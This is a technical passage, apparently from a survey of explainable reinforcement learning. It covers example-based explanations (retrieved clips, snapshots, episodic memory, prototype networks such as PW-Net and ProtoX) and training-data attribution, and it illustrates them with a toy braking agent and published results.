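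ASQ-IT searches rollouts from a simulator. The source of the Dataset Similarity Explanation's clips is less clear. Towers's thesis describes a memory of how a pretrained agent has behaved, which suggests rollouts, and for the later experiment Towers ran each of the four finished agents for 10,000 steps. But the paper on that experiment, by Towers and colleagues, describes the clip as coming from a similar observation "within their training". The source matters when a clip shows the agent making a mistake. If the clip is from a rollout, the agent would probably make the mistake again, but if it is from a training log, the agent may have since learned to avoid it.

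Training logs are still useful because they contain actions that the finished agent never takes. Somebody might ask why the agent didn't coast at d = 8 and v = 5. No rollout of the greedy policy will show it coasting there, but experience A shows a collision after coasting in almost the same state. Experience A needs a different caption, such as "what happened when an earlier version coasted".

Even then, A is only rough evidence about coasting now. The Q-value of 4 for coasting assumes that the agent coasts once and then follows its finished policy, which would probably brake at the next step. In A, the earlier version may have kept coasting until it hit the obstacle. A developer with a simulator could get better evidence by restoring the present state, forcing the agent to coast for one step and recording what it does next under the finished policy.

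### Snapshots recorded during training

An earlier design collects its cases while the agent is learning. Dao, Mishra and Lee (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Monitor for Snapshot Recording*, attach a second model, the monitor, to an agent trained with Double DQN, a version of DQN that reduces overestimated Q-values. The monitor learns to predict the agent's Q-values by comparing each new state-action pair x with a small set of stored examples:

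Q̂(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

Here k measures similarity. It is close to 1 for nearly identical pairs and close to 0 for very different ones. Each example xᵢ has a weight wᵢ, which can be positive or negative. The training method, sparse Bayesian learning, drops examples that contribute little to the prediction. The examples it keeps are candidates for permanent storage as "snapshots", each consisting of an image, an action and a weight.

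The monitor stores snapshots only if its predictions are good enough. Its error had to be less than a tenth of the error from always predicting the average Q-value in the two Atari games, and less than half of it in a simple maze. If a new candidate is almost the same as a stored snapshot, the monitor updates the stored snapshot's weight instead of adding the new one. By the end of training, it had stored 764 snapshots for Pong and 993 for Ms. Pac-Man, but only 221 and 236 were active, meaning their weights were not close to zero.

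To explain a decision, the program retrieves the three most relevant snapshots. Dao and colleagues display snapshots alongside Q-values. For the maze, they draw a contour plot of the highest Q-value at each position and place some of the active snapshots on it, with their weights. For Pong, they show the Q-values for each frame with the game screen and the three most similar snapshots. At one point, all three snapshots show the agent about to hit the ball with the edge of its paddle, a shot it used repeatedly to beat its opponent. A viewer can see how promising the agent considers the position and which earlier moments resemble it.

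The monitor measures similarity by multiplying a score for the states by a score for the actions. If someone asked about braking, this would lower experience A's score, because the agent coasted in it, and could put B first. For the Pong display, however, Dao and colleagues describe comparing the current screen with the snapshot images, so the action may not affect the score there.

Dao and colleagues used the snapshots to propose a reason why their Ms. Pac-Man agent played worse than people do. Some snapshots with large positive weights showed the agent moving towards food with a ghost nearby. The researchers concluded that the agent valued food too highly compared with staying alive, and suggested that an imbalance between positive and negative rewards in the replay buffer might be the cause. They didn't test either claim, which could be done by changing the balance of the buffer, retraining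 the agent and checking whether it avoided ghosts more often.

Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in a survey with the same title as Saulières's, class this work among methods that identify influential training experiences. They add that it is unclear how to use the snapshots to remove unwanted behaviour. A more basic difficulty is that the weights belong to the monitor, not the agent. Setting a snapshot's weight to zero changes the monitor's prediction but leaves the agent's network unchanged. A large weight therefore shows that an example is useful for approximating the agent's Q-values, but not that the agent would have learned something else without that experience.

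Later work used the snapshots in training. Dao and Lee, in *Relevant Experiences in Replay Buffer*, ask whether an agent should prioritize some experiences over others during replay. In Dao's *Snapshot-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the monitor tags relevant experiences in the buffer, and a set share of each training sample must come from them. Dao tried this method in 11 Atari games and also worked on reducing the number of snapshots, since several hundred are too many for a person to examine.

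### Agents that recount the memories they used

In the designs described so far, the agent doesn't use the retrieved case to make its decision. *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2022) describes an agent with its own memory. Alongside the usual neural network, the agent has a small set of memory units that each store a state and an estimate of its value. The memory learns most from states that the network evaluates inaccurately, so it tends to store difficult situations.

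When the agent evaluates a state, it finds the closest memory and combines the two estimates:

V = β × V(memory) + (1 − β) × V(network)

The weight β is close to 1 when the stored state is similar to the present one and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. If the memory gives a value of 10, the network gives 4 and β is 0.75, the combined value is 8.5.

The explanation comes from a test run after training. At every step, the program records the closest memory, its value, the weight β and the agent's action. Afterwards it keeps only the entry with the highest β for each memory and deletes all entries with β below 0.5, where the network contributed more than the memory. The remaining entries form a short list of states and actions in the order the agent used them.

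The states in these cases form during training, but the actions come from the finished agent, so the list can't contain an outdated action like the one in experience A. A stored state may be a blend of several moments rather than an exact recording of one, because each unit's state shifts during training as new states arrive.

The weight β here measures how much the memory contributed to a value the agent actually used. If the agent chooses actions directly from its values, the memory also affected the choice. If a separate policy chooses the actions, the memory affects them only indirectly, through the values used to train that policy.

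Blakeman and Mareschal tested the explanations by giving them to new agents. Whenever a new agent came close enough to a state on the list, it could use the listed action and value. Agents that had a memory of the same kind could instead start with the listed entries already in it. There were two kinds of task:

- In two grid worlds, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding harmful squares. The researchers trained 12 agents for 1,000 episodes and took explanations from the best one. New agents that received its final explanation solved both grids in about 250 episodes.
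- In the mountain car task, a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to reach the top. The researchers trained 50 agents and gave explanations from the best one to 50 new agents. These earned more reward on average and learned faster, but the best of them did no better than the best of the original agents.

A list of states and actions can describe a poor policy as clearly as a good one. In the grid worlds, explanations from earlier in the original agent's training also made new agents learn quickly, but typically limited how well they eventually played.

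The most informative comparison group received a random selection of the memories used in the test run. In the grid worlds, these agents did only slightly worse than those given the proper explanation, and still learned much faster than agents given none. In the mountain car task, they did substantially worse. Choosing memories by β therefore made a clear difference in mountain car, the harder task, while almost any of the memories helped in the grid worlds.

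This experiment shows that the lists contain useful information about how to do the task. It is weaker evidence that the lists explain the agent to a person. The new agents received numerical values as well as actions, and Blakeman and Mareschal suggest that the values may be why even random memories helped. The researchers also took every explanation from the best agent in a group, so the new agents benefited from the whole group's exploration.

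Wai, Geng and colleagues have since applied a memory of episodes to teams of agents in the strategy game StarCraft. Their model encodes the agents' action sequences and combines them into descriptions of the team's strategies, which participants in a user study found understandable.

### How retrieval fails

Two states can be close in an embedding even if the agent acts for different reasons in each. Suppose the embedding were just the braking agent's margin. At d = 2 and v = 2, the vehicle is moving slowly right in front of the obstacle, and at d = 20 and v = 11, it is far away but very fast. The margin is 3 in both states, so the distance between them in the embedding would be zero. A hidden layer contains much more information than one margin, but it is also trained to predict values, so it can place states close together just because their expected returns are similar.

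Retrieval can also fail to show why an agent acted if two possible causes always occur together. For the Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle, clips from ordinary play would look the same if the agents had relied on the ball instead. Exposing that shortcut required changing the game, not just searching old recordings.

The search returns a case even when the situation is new and no case is close to it. At d = 25 and v = 9, the braking agent coasts, and the nearest experience in (d, v) is C, at a distance of 6.4. C shows the vehicle coasting safely at a speed of 5. The log can't show whether coasting is safe at nearly twice that speed, yet the clip would look as convincing as one from an almost identical state.

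A similar case may also have had no effect on what the agent learned. A rollout certainly had none, because it took place after learning had ended. A case from the training log may also have had little or no effect. If the log held a hundred experiences like B, removing B would probably change very little.

### Checks for a retrieved clip

Several simple checks could catch some of these failures. They are proposals, not tests that the researchers above report.

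The first check is to compare the clip's opening action with the agent's current one. Experience A fails because the agent coasts at the start, and B passes. To check the rest of the clip, one can give each recorded observation to the trained agent and see which action it chooses. If that action differs from the recorded one, the clip no longer shows the current policy and should end there or carry a label saying so.

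A developer should separately check whether the clip's outcome is typical. If a simulator can restore the present state, the developer can run the finished agent from that state 50 times and count how often the result resembles the clip. If the clip shows a safe stop but 10 of the 50 runs end in a collision, the explanation should include that figure. Without a simulator, the developer can compare the clip's discounted return with the agent's Q-value. A large difference is worth investigating, though a single return can differ from an accurate Q-value by chance.

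The program should also show each clip's distance from the present state, along with a reference value, such as the usual distance between a recorded state and its nearest neighbour from another episode. If the present state is much further than that from its match, the program should report that it found no close case. This check can still miss some unfamiliar states, because a network can give an unfamiliar image nearly the same embedding as a familiar one.

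The developer can repeat the search with a different embedding to find out how much the results depend on that choice. The developer can also try an embedding from an untrained copy of the network. If that search returns the same clips, it is matching images and doesn't depend on anything the agent learned.

A larger test would measure whether the clips predict behaviour. The developer removes some complete rollouts from the memory and retrieves a clip for each of their states. A program then counts how often the clip's actions and rewards match those of the real continuation over the next 50 steps. The developer should compare the result with that of clips chosen at random from those that start with the same action, much as Blakeman and Mareschal compared their explanations with random memories. If the nearest clips predict no better than the random ones, the similarity search adds nothing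 beyond what the agent's next action already predicts.

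## Policies that decide by comparison with example states

A designer can build a policy that chooses an action by measuring how close the current state is to a few stored example states, or prototypes. The example a user sees is then part of the calculation that produced the action, whereas a retrieved clip usually has no effect on the agent it explains.

Two experiences from the braking agent's log are enough to build a policy that decides by comparison. B is the prototype for braking and D is the prototype for coasting, and the policy takes the action of whichever is closer to the current state in distance and speed. At d = 8 and v = 5, B is 1.12 away and D is 4 away, so the vehicle brakes. "This state is closer to B than to D" fully explains the decision. The explanation is also easy to test, because replacing B with a state 5 units from the current one would make the vehicle coast.

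The explanation is faithful to the new policy, but not necessarily to the original agent. Both choose the same action in all four logged states, but they can differ elsewhere. At d = 8 and v = 3, D is 2 away and B is about 2.7 away, so the new policy coasts, while the original agent would brake because its Q-values are 9 for braking and 8 for coasting. The comparison also doesn't show that the original agent learned to brake because of B.

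### The Prototype-Wrapper Network

In 2023, Kenny, Tucker and Shah, in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, presented the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), which adds prototypes to an agent that has finished training. As Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, describe it, PW-Net keeps all of the original network except the last layer. These frozen layers serve as an encoder, which computes an embedding z of the state. PW-Net then computes the action in three steps:

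1. A small projection network for each prototype converts z into a new list of numbers, zᵢⱼ, where i is the action and j the prototype.
2. A formula scores how close zᵢⱼ is to the prototype pᵢⱼ, which is an example state that has passed through the same encoder and projection.
3. Each action's output is the sum of its similarity scores, multiplied by fixed weights.

In symbols, with D as the distance between zᵢⱼ and pᵢⱼ and ε as a tiny constant:

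similarity = log[(D² + 1) / (D² + ε)]

actionᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ × similarityᵢⱼ

With ε = 0.00001, the score is 11.5 for a perfect match, 0.69 at a distance of 1 and 0.22 at a distance of 2. No state can score higher than the prototype, so each action's prototype should be a state in which the original agent takes that action decisively.

People choose the prototypes and the weights in advance. For a simulated racing car, Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, a copy of the code's documentation, lists prototypes for turning left, turning right, accelerating and braking. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same design to run a battery and a hydrogen store beside a solar plant. Its example for discharging the battery has a high electricity price, little solar power and a full battery.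 Similarity to the charging example is weighted 1, and similarity to the discharging example is weighted −1. If the similarity scores are 2 for charging and 0.5 for discharging, the output is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the battery charges.

Training PW-Net changes only the projections. The developer runs the original agent, records its states and actions, and adjusts the projections until PW-Net's outputs match the recorded actions as closely as possible.

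Kenny and colleagues report that PW-Net does not perform worse than the original agent, usually called the black box. Later results are mixed. Borzillo and colleagues report rewards of 218.57 for PW-Net and 218.41 for the black box in Car Racing, but 10.72 and 11.94 in Pong. In three of the four versions of the storage problem that Xiong and colleagues tested, PW-Net's reward was within about 7 per cent of the black box's. In the most complete version, with both kinds of storage and all their costs, PW-Net's reward was 7.43, which is 40 per cent below the black box's 12.42.

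### ProtoX: similar images and similar scenarios

*ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) explains an agent without using any part of its network. ProtoX is a separate model that learns to predict the agent's actions from 30,000 recorded states and actions, so it needs its own measure of which states are alike. Ragodos and colleagues distinguish states that are visually similar from states that belong to the same scenario, meaning that the agent takes the same action in them for similar reasons. In Super Mario Bros., for example, a hole and a green pipe look different but belong to the same scenario because the agent has to jump over both.

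ProtoX first learns visual similarity. Its encoder trains on sets of four frames: a starting frame, a second close to it in time with the same action, a third close to it in time with a different action, and a fourth from a distant moment. The encoder learns to place the first and second frames closer together than the first and third, and closer together than the third and fourth. The agent's actions help define this measure of similarity, so it is not purely visual.

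The encoder's weights then stay fixed, and an extra layer, a matrix A, adapts the distances to the task. A penalty on ‖AᵀA − I‖², where I is the identity matrix, limits how much the distances change, because a matrix with AᵀA = I would preserve them all. In one example, the 30 states most similar to a jump over a hole all came from jumps over a hole before the extra layer was added. Afterwards, some came from jumps over a pipe.

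The prototypes start as adjustable lists of numbers. Every 25 rounds of training, ProtoX replaces each one with the encoding of the nearest real frame, so that a person can look at it. ProtoX also learns weights that let each prototype count for or against any action. At the end it merges duplicates, which reduced 350 prototypes to 17 for one level of Super Mario Bros.

Ragodos and colleagues measured how often ProtoX chose the same action as the agent. They also tested it on frames where the agent had just changed its action, since successive frames look almost identical and users are likely to ask about the change. For comparison, they trained an ordinary image network without prototypes on the same recordings. The table shows agreement with the agent in per cent.

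| Game | ProtoX, all frames | ProtoX, action changes | Ordinary network, all frames | Ordinary network, action changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95 | 84 | 95 | 80 |
| Seaquest | 96 | 87 | 98 | 99 |
| Super Mario Bros. 1-1 | 93 | 94 | 99 | 97 |
| Super Mario Bros. 8-3 | 95 | 89 | 99 | 99 |

Using prototypes lowered agreement by about 3 percentage points on average. The loss was larger at some action changes. In Seaquest, ProtoX missed 13 per cent of the action changes, compared with 1 per cent for the ordinary network. Ragodos and colleagues don't compare game scores, because they want ProtoX to explain the agent, not to play well.

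### Choosing prototypes automatically

A person who can see the road can easily pick out a clear example of braking. Picking examples by hand is much harder in Humanoid Standup, which simulates a body with 17 continuous controls and represents its state as a list of physical measurements. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) replace the human choice with a program that selects one recorded state per action.

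The program first runs the black box and stores the encoder's output and the action for each state. A small network then compresses each output to 50 numbers. It is trained to pull states with the same action towards a common reference point, push states with other actions away from it, and preserve the local shape of the data. This last aim assumes that the states lie near a curved surface, or manifold, which small flat patches can approximate. After training, the recorded state nearest to each reference point becomes a prototype. The second stage trains a PW-Net with these prototypes in the usual way.

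With continuous controls, the program labels each state by its strongest control, ignoring the sign unless the designers have split the two directions, as they did for steering. For a walking robot, bending a joint hard and straightening it hard can therefore fall into the same class and share one example.

The table shows the average rewards, where higher is better.

| Task | Automatic prototypes | PW-Net | Black box |
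|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 220.91 | 220.72 | 219.56 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.10 | 308.27 | 312.32 |
| Humanoid Standup | 75,113 | 74,980 | 74,931 |
| Pong | 14.96 | 10.72 | 12.07 |
| Lunar Lander | 218.01 | 216.38 | 214.75 |
| Acrobot | −83.12 | −84.67 | −85.54 |

Automatic selection kept the reward close to the black box's in five tasks and raised it in Pong. These results are weaker evidence that the program chooses prototypes as well as a person does, because only Car Racing and Pong had human-chosen prototypes, and Vamshi and Yang took PW-Net's scores for those two tasks from the original publication instead of rerunning the method. In the other tasks, simple rules chose PW-Net's examples.

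The choice of prototypes can greatly affect the reward. When Vamshi and Yang used the centres of clusters found by k-means, a standard way to group data, the reward fell to −19.47 in Pong and −423.41 in Lunar Lander. Their own selection method takes about seven hours to run, or two if run in parallel.

Borzillo and colleagues avoid hand-picked prototypes in another way. Their Shared-PW-Net learns both the weights and a pool of prototypes that several actions can share. In Car Racing, one prototype served for both steering left and accelerating. Sharing saves human effort but makes an example's meaning less clear. Xiong and colleagues set their weights by hand to avoid this problem.

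### High reward without close agreement

A policy can match the black box's reward and still make different decisions, so Borzillo and colleagues measured both reward and agreement between decisions. They measured agreement by the mean squared difference between the two policies' actions in Car Racing and by the percentage of identical actions in Pong. They also tested two simpler versions of PW-Net with learned prototypes. One matched its prototypes to real states only at the end of training, and the other did so at regular intervals.

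| Policy | Car Racing reward | Car Racing difference | Pong reward | Pong agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 218.41 | – | 11.94 | – |
| PW-Net | 218.57 | 0.06 | 10.72 | 88.9% |
| Shared-PW-Net | 219.35 | 0.44 | 13.03 | 88.1% |
| Learned prototypes, matched at end | 112.05 | 343.80 | 8.85 | 84.8% |
| Learned prototypes, matched regularly | 111.97 | 2.88 | 9.97 | 81.7% |

The last two policies earned almost the same reward in Car Racing, although one differed from the black box over a hundred times as much as the other. In Pong, Shared-PW-Net scored higher than the black box while choosing a different action in about one of every eight decisions. Some of those differences may be harmless, since Pong has six actions for moving a paddle up or down, but a perfect copy of the black box could not have outscored it.

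This also affects how to read the higher Pong score of Vamshi and Yang, who do not report how often their PW-Net chooses the same action as the original agent. They see some independence from the original as an advantage, because good prototypes may help PW-Net generalise better than the black box. That is reasonable if the developer deploys PW-Net in place of the original. If the original stays in control, the prototypes wrongly explain every decision on which the two differ. Even when the two policies choose the same action, they may do so for different reasons.

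An imitator's small mistakes can also accumulate. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Akrour, Tateo and Peters, 2020) points out that they lead the imitator into states the original policy rarely visited, where it is likely to make more. The resulting gap between the two can grow with the square of the task's length. The paper adds that a simple policy may need a different strategy, such as crawling where a large network would run, which it won't learn by imitation.

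### Learning with prototypes from the start

A prototype policy can instead learn directly from rewards, so that there is no original agent for it to misrepresent. *This State Looks Like That* (2026) does this with ProtoSAC, a version of Soft Actor-Critic whose actor uses prototypes. Each prototype represents a cluster of states and has its own bell-shaped distribution of actions. The agent mixes these distributions according to how similar the current state is to each prototype. If two prototypes have distributions centred on brake pressures of 0.8 and 0.1, with weights of 90 and 10 per cent, the average pressure is 0.73.

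ProtoSAC matched the performance of standard SAC on eight continuous tasks, from balancing a pendulum to landing a spacecraft. The shares show how much each prototype contributed to an action, but not why training linked the prototype to that action. The reason depends on the critic's estimates and the experience they were learned from.

Akrour and colleagues had earlier trained a policy of this kind without an encoder. It measures the straight-line distance between the current state and a few prototypes, which are states the agent visited, and blends the actions attached to them. If no prototype is close, the policy outputs a default action of zero, so the program can report that a state is unfamiliar.

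They tested the policy on seven tasks against neural networks trained with PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO. With the largest number of prototypes, 20 or 40 depending on the task, it beat PPO on five tasks and TRPO on two. With the smallest number, 5 or 10, it was much easier to inspect, but both algorithms beat it on every task. Even with 40 prototypes, a simulated two-legged walker kept its balance but didn't walk.

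### What makes two states similar

A reader can check from a PW-Net's weights that similarity to the braking example increases braking, but can't read how the encoder and projections, which are still neural networks, produce the similarity score. Retrieved clips couldn't expose the Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle, and a PW-Net around such an agent couldn't either. Its example frame would be part of the calculation, but the frame would show both the ball and the paddle, so a reader couldn't tell which one the agent relied on.

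Another problem with ProtoX is that it uses its own encoder, not the agent's. Ragodos and colleagues trained a Mario agent that never jumps and always runs into the first enemy. ProtoX compared the collision with a frame from the start of the game, where the path was clear. To find out why, the researchers masked patches of that frame and measured the change in similarity, much as in perturbation saliency mapping. Only the sky seemed to matter, and they concluded that the agent looked only at the sky. But the test shows what ProtoX used, which may differ from what the agent's own network responds to. Since the agent never jumps, ProtoX can ignore enemies and still predict that it won't jump.

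Akrour and colleagues avoid a hidden similarity measure by using the plain distance between states, but this works only when the state is a list of meaningful quantities in sensible units. They leave images to future work.

A viewer may not understand the agent's action even when the comparison is accurate. In Seaquest, the agent had learned to fire before enemies came onto the screen, so some of ProtoX's prototypes show a submarine shooting at nothing. A viewer has to know the game to guess that the agent was anticipating an enemy.

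### Tests with people

Kenny and colleagues found in a user study that PW-Net helped people judge when to trust an agent and do better at a task, compared with black boxes and standard explanation methods. Vamshi and Yang ran a smaller comparison with two groups of 25 people. One group saw the automatically chosen prototypes for Car Racing, and the other read that no explanation was available. Everyone then rated how safely the car would drive in ten ordinary scenes, where it drove safely, and ten scenes where new road types or red obstacles caused it to fail.

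The groups gave similar ratings to the ordinary scenes. In the other scenes, people who had seen the prototypes anticipated failure better, while the group without them tended to overestimate safety. But the prototypes also showed people what the car's usual roads looked like, which could have been enough to make a red obstacle seem suspicious. A third group with random frames from the same roads would have shown whether the choice of prototypes mattered. Participants rated the human-chosen examples as slightly more representative of every action except acceleration.

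Kenny (2024) has since moved from example states to named concepts with a related method called CW-Net. In a test on a real self-driving car, its explanations helped the person behind the wheel predict the car's behaviour. An illustration that MIT News published in September 2026 shows a car detecting people on a crossing and displaying "approaching pedestrians". With a named concept, the driver doesn't have to guess what the current scene shares with an example, but someone must first decide which concepts the system can name.

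## Finding the experiences that caused a decision

A retrieved clip or a prototype can show that the present state resembles an earlier one, but neither shows which experience taught the agent to act as it does. Answering that takes a comparison between two agents: the real one, and one that learned in the same way from a log with the experience removed. The influence of an experience e is the difference between them:

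influence of e = f(agent trained without e) − f(agent trained with e)

The function f is whatever the developer wants to explain, such as the Q-value margin of a decision or the agent's average return. Some papers use the opposite sign, so a positive score can mean that an experience helped or that it did harm.

For the braking agent, suppose that training fitted the coasting formula to the returns of the three coasting experiences: 4.25 for A, 10 for C and 12 for D. The formula has three unknown numbers (a constant, a weight for distance and a weight for speed), so three returns are just enough to fix it at 10 + 0.5d − 2v. Without A, only two returns remain and the agent has to leave something out. If it leaves out distance, the formula becomes 12.5 − 0.5v. At the present speed of 5, coasting then has a Q-value of 10 against 7 for braking, so the vehicle coasts. Removing A changes the margin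 of braking over coasting from 3 to −3. (Leaving out speed instead gives coasting a Q-value of 12, so the vehicle coasts in that case too.)

Now suppose that B's return was 6.5, exactly what the braking formula already predicted. B then gave the agent no error to correct, so removing it changes nothing. The agent brakes because of A, even though B looked like the better clip to show a user because the vehicle brakes in it.

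An experience's influence also depends on what else is in the log. If the log held a second collision identical to A, removing only one of them would not change the formula, but removing both would make the vehicle coast. An experience with zero influence can therefore still belong to a group that affected the decision.

### When a missing experience would change the later data

Because an agent gathers its own training data, removing experience A from the braking agent's history would also change what it experienced afterwards. Without that collision, the agent would keep coasting towards obstacles, probably collide a few episodes later, and then learn to brake anyway. A therefore determines the outcome when the log is fixed, but in a fresh training run it may only make the agent learn to brake sooner.

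Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, gives a formal account of this difference. In a replay, the altered learner goes through the same recorded data as before. In what Rege calls a conditional intervention, everything up to and including the chosen experience stays as it was, but the learner doesn't learn from that experience, and it collects all later data anew. For small changes in the weight of an experience, the two are related as follows:

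influence with new data = average influence in replay + effect of the change in which data the learner collects

The last term is zero if the later data don't depend on the learner, as in offline reinforcement learning. Otherwise it can be large. Rege proves that replay and intervention can give influences with opposite signs even in a two-round bandit, a simple problem in which the learner picks one of two slot machines each time. (The paper illustrates this with a learner that corrects itself after a reward of zero. Under the learning rule in the paper, a reward of zero changes nothing, so the illustration suits a different learner.)

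More replays would not solve the problem, because a replay contains no information about how the environment would have responded to a different learner. Rege constructs environments that give identical results in every replay of every possible log, although the true influence differs from one environment to another.

This problem can be solved if the learner affects the data only through its actions and the action probabilities are known. Each recorded continuation is weighted by its probability under the altered learner divided by its probability under the original. For example, if the original learner took two recorded actions with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and the altered learner would have taken them with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, that continuation counts half as much. This works only if the original learner could have produced every continuation that the altered one could.

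Replay is also a good approximation if the learning rate is small and the policy keeps a reasonable probability for every action. The gap between the two influences then shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

Rege recommends stating three things about any influence score: what is removed, what happens to the later data, and which result is measured. Published methods differ on all three.

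### Influential transitions in patient records

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, study a case in which the data are fixed. Off-policy evaluation estimates the return a policy would earn from data that a different policy collected. In medicine, for example, researchers may want to assess a treatment policy from records of what doctors did. A transition's influence is how much removing it changes the estimate, and the method flags any transition whose influence exceeds 5 per cent.

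Their main estimator predicts a Q-value by averaging over similar recorded cases, called neighbours. If N neighbours have an average value of q, removing one with a value of y changes the average by

(q − y) / (N − 1)

Suppose a state's neighbours have an average value of 5, and one with a value of 15 is removed. The average falls by 10 if there were two neighbours, but by only 0.1 if there were 101. The change also affects the estimates for earlier states that lead to this one. Gottesman and colleagues derive an exact formula for the total effect, so they don't have to refit the estimator for each transition. The most influential transitions have few neighbours, follow the policy under evaluation and lead to an unusual return.

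They tested the method on a simulator of tumour growth, with a policy that gives chemotherapy for 15 months and then stops. With plenty of data, the estimate was off by less than 1 per cent and the method flagged nothing. With too little data, the error was 38 per cent, and the method flagged a sequence that ended in a state with no neighbours to continue from, which a program can detect without an expert. In two other cases, the flagged transitions needed a doctor's judgement. The transitions were typical responses to treatment in one case (8 per cent error) and extreme outliers in the other (23 per cent error).

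The researchers also applied the method to 6,863 transitions from 346 intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure, and it flagged six. One, with an influence of 29 per cent, showed a sudden, untreated drop in blood pressure in a patient who was alert and otherwise stable. An intensive-care doctor judged that the drop was either a measurement error or a brief dip of no clinical importance. When the researchers replaced the reading with the patient's last normal one, the transition was no longer influential. In another, treatment seemed to come one step too late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp.

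These influences explain the estimated value of a treatment policy, but not why the policy recommends a treatment, because the policy came from a separate group of patients and stayed the same throughout. The influences also depend on the estimator. When Gottesman and colleagues applied three other estimators to one simulated dataset, the five most influential patient histories were different for each one.

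### Retraining without a cluster of trajectories

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, explain an agent's decisions by actually removing data and retraining. To limit the number of training runs, they remove groups of trajectories from an offline dataset:

1. A neural network turns each recorded trajectory into an embedding.
2. A clustering program groups similar trajectories.
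3. For each cluster, a new agent trains on all the data except that cluster.
4. To explain an action, the program looks for clusters whose removal makes the new agent act differently in the same state. If there are several, it favours the one whose removal changes the dataset least.

With ten clusters, this takes ten extra training runs, however many trajectories there are. But the explanation is coarse, because it links a decision to a whole cluster, not to a particular trajectory in it.

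In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the results. They had some of the original code for a small grid world but had to write the rest, and they added two games, Breakout and Q\*bert. The table shows which claims they could confirm.

| Claim | Grid world | Seaquest | HalfCheetah (running robot) | Breakout | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
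| Removing a cluster lowers the predicted return from the start | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Clusters match recognisable behaviours | yes | no | no | unclear | unclear |
| Distant trajectories influence decisions | yes | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| People can identify the influential trajectories | unclear | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The claim that distant trajectories influence decisions matters most for the difference between influence and similarity, and only the grid world supports it. In one state, the method attributed the agent's move to the right to eight trajectories. Abdel Sadek and colleagues plotted several of these and found that they were far away. But removing this cluster of trajectories made all four directions equally good, which is weaker evidence than a clear switch to another direction. On a larger grid of 11 by 11 squares,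 the average distance between a state and the trajectories that explained its action was mostly more than 6.

The researchers asked 20 people which trajectory best explained an action. About 72.5 per cent of answers picked an influential trajectory, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, since two of the four options were influential. The researchers considered the sample too small to confirm the claim.

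A lower predicted return after removal is also ambiguous, because training on less data usually produces a worse agent. *TREX* raises this problem for agents with two objectives, such as speed and saving energy. Its score is therefore highest when removing a cluster improves one objective and worsens the other, which a smaller dataset alone would be less likely to cause. However, the clusters in *TREX* come from rollouts of the finished agent, and the retrained agents are imitations of it. The scores therefore show which behaviours matter for training an imitation, but they don't identify the experiences that shaped the original agent.

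*Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) attributes actions to shorter segments rather than whole trajectories, because a long trajectory can contain several behaviours.

### Masks for experiences in a replay buffer

An agent that trains for a million steps collects about a million experiences. Retraining without each one would take a million runs of a million steps. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by preparing for the removal during training.

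Every experience gets a random mask that selects about half of the network's parameters. When the agent learns from an experience, it uses and updates only the parameters in that mask. The other half never receives a direct update from the experience, so it can stand in for an agent trained without it. The influence on the return, for example, is

influence = return with the untouched half − return with the whole network

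The removed experience still affects the untouched half indirectly, because other experiences also update that half and their targets depend partly on parameters that the removed experience changed. The proof that the method works assumes that these indirect effects are negligible. The rest of the replay buffer also stays the same, so the method estimates influence in a replay, not in a new training run.

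Hiraoka and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots. They checked whether the half that had learned from an experience fitted it better than the half that hadn't, as it should. For the Q-values, it did for more than 90 per cent of the experiences in every task. For the policy, it did for more than 70 per cent with a hopping robot and more than 80 or 90 per cent with the others. Chance would give 50 per cent. This is a fairly easy test, because it checks only the direction of an experience's effect on how well that same experience is fitted, and doesn't compare the scores with the results of real retraining.

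The method is much faster than retraining. For a simulated humanoid, it took about 39 hours, while the researchers estimated that retraining would take 462 days. Both figures are for groups of 5,000 experiences. Retraining without each experience in turn would take 5,000 times as long, or more than 6,000 years.

The researchers also used the scores to repair agents. They ran ten training runs per task, picked the two worst, and switched to the half-network that excluded the most harmful group. In the hopping task, the average return rose from about 1,000 to more than 3,000. Some of the harmful experiences showed the robot stumbling or falling. But each group has its own half-network, and the researchers chose the one with the highest measured return. Picking the best of more than a hundred half-networks could raise the return even if the masks had nothing to do with harmful data. Picking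 the best of the same number of random masks would show how much of the gain comes from selection alone.

### Gradient scores for PPO agents

For PPO, which learns from a fresh batch of records in each round, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, restrict the question to a single round and ask which records in its batch pushed the policy towards a given result. The score adds up a product of two gradients over the updates that used the record:

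score = Σ (gradient of the target) · (gradient of the training objective for this record)

The first gradient is the direction of change in the network's weights that would increase the target, and the second is the direction in which the record pushed them. Suppose a network has two weights and the target's gradient is (2, 1). A record with a gradient of (1, −1) scores 2 − 1 = 1, so it raised the target slightly, while a record with a gradient of (−1, 0) scores −2, so it lowered it.

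Hu and colleagues define two targets. To explain a decision, they use the log probability of the chosen action in that state. To explain learning in general, they use a stand-in for the expected return that rises when the policy makes better-than-average actions more probable.

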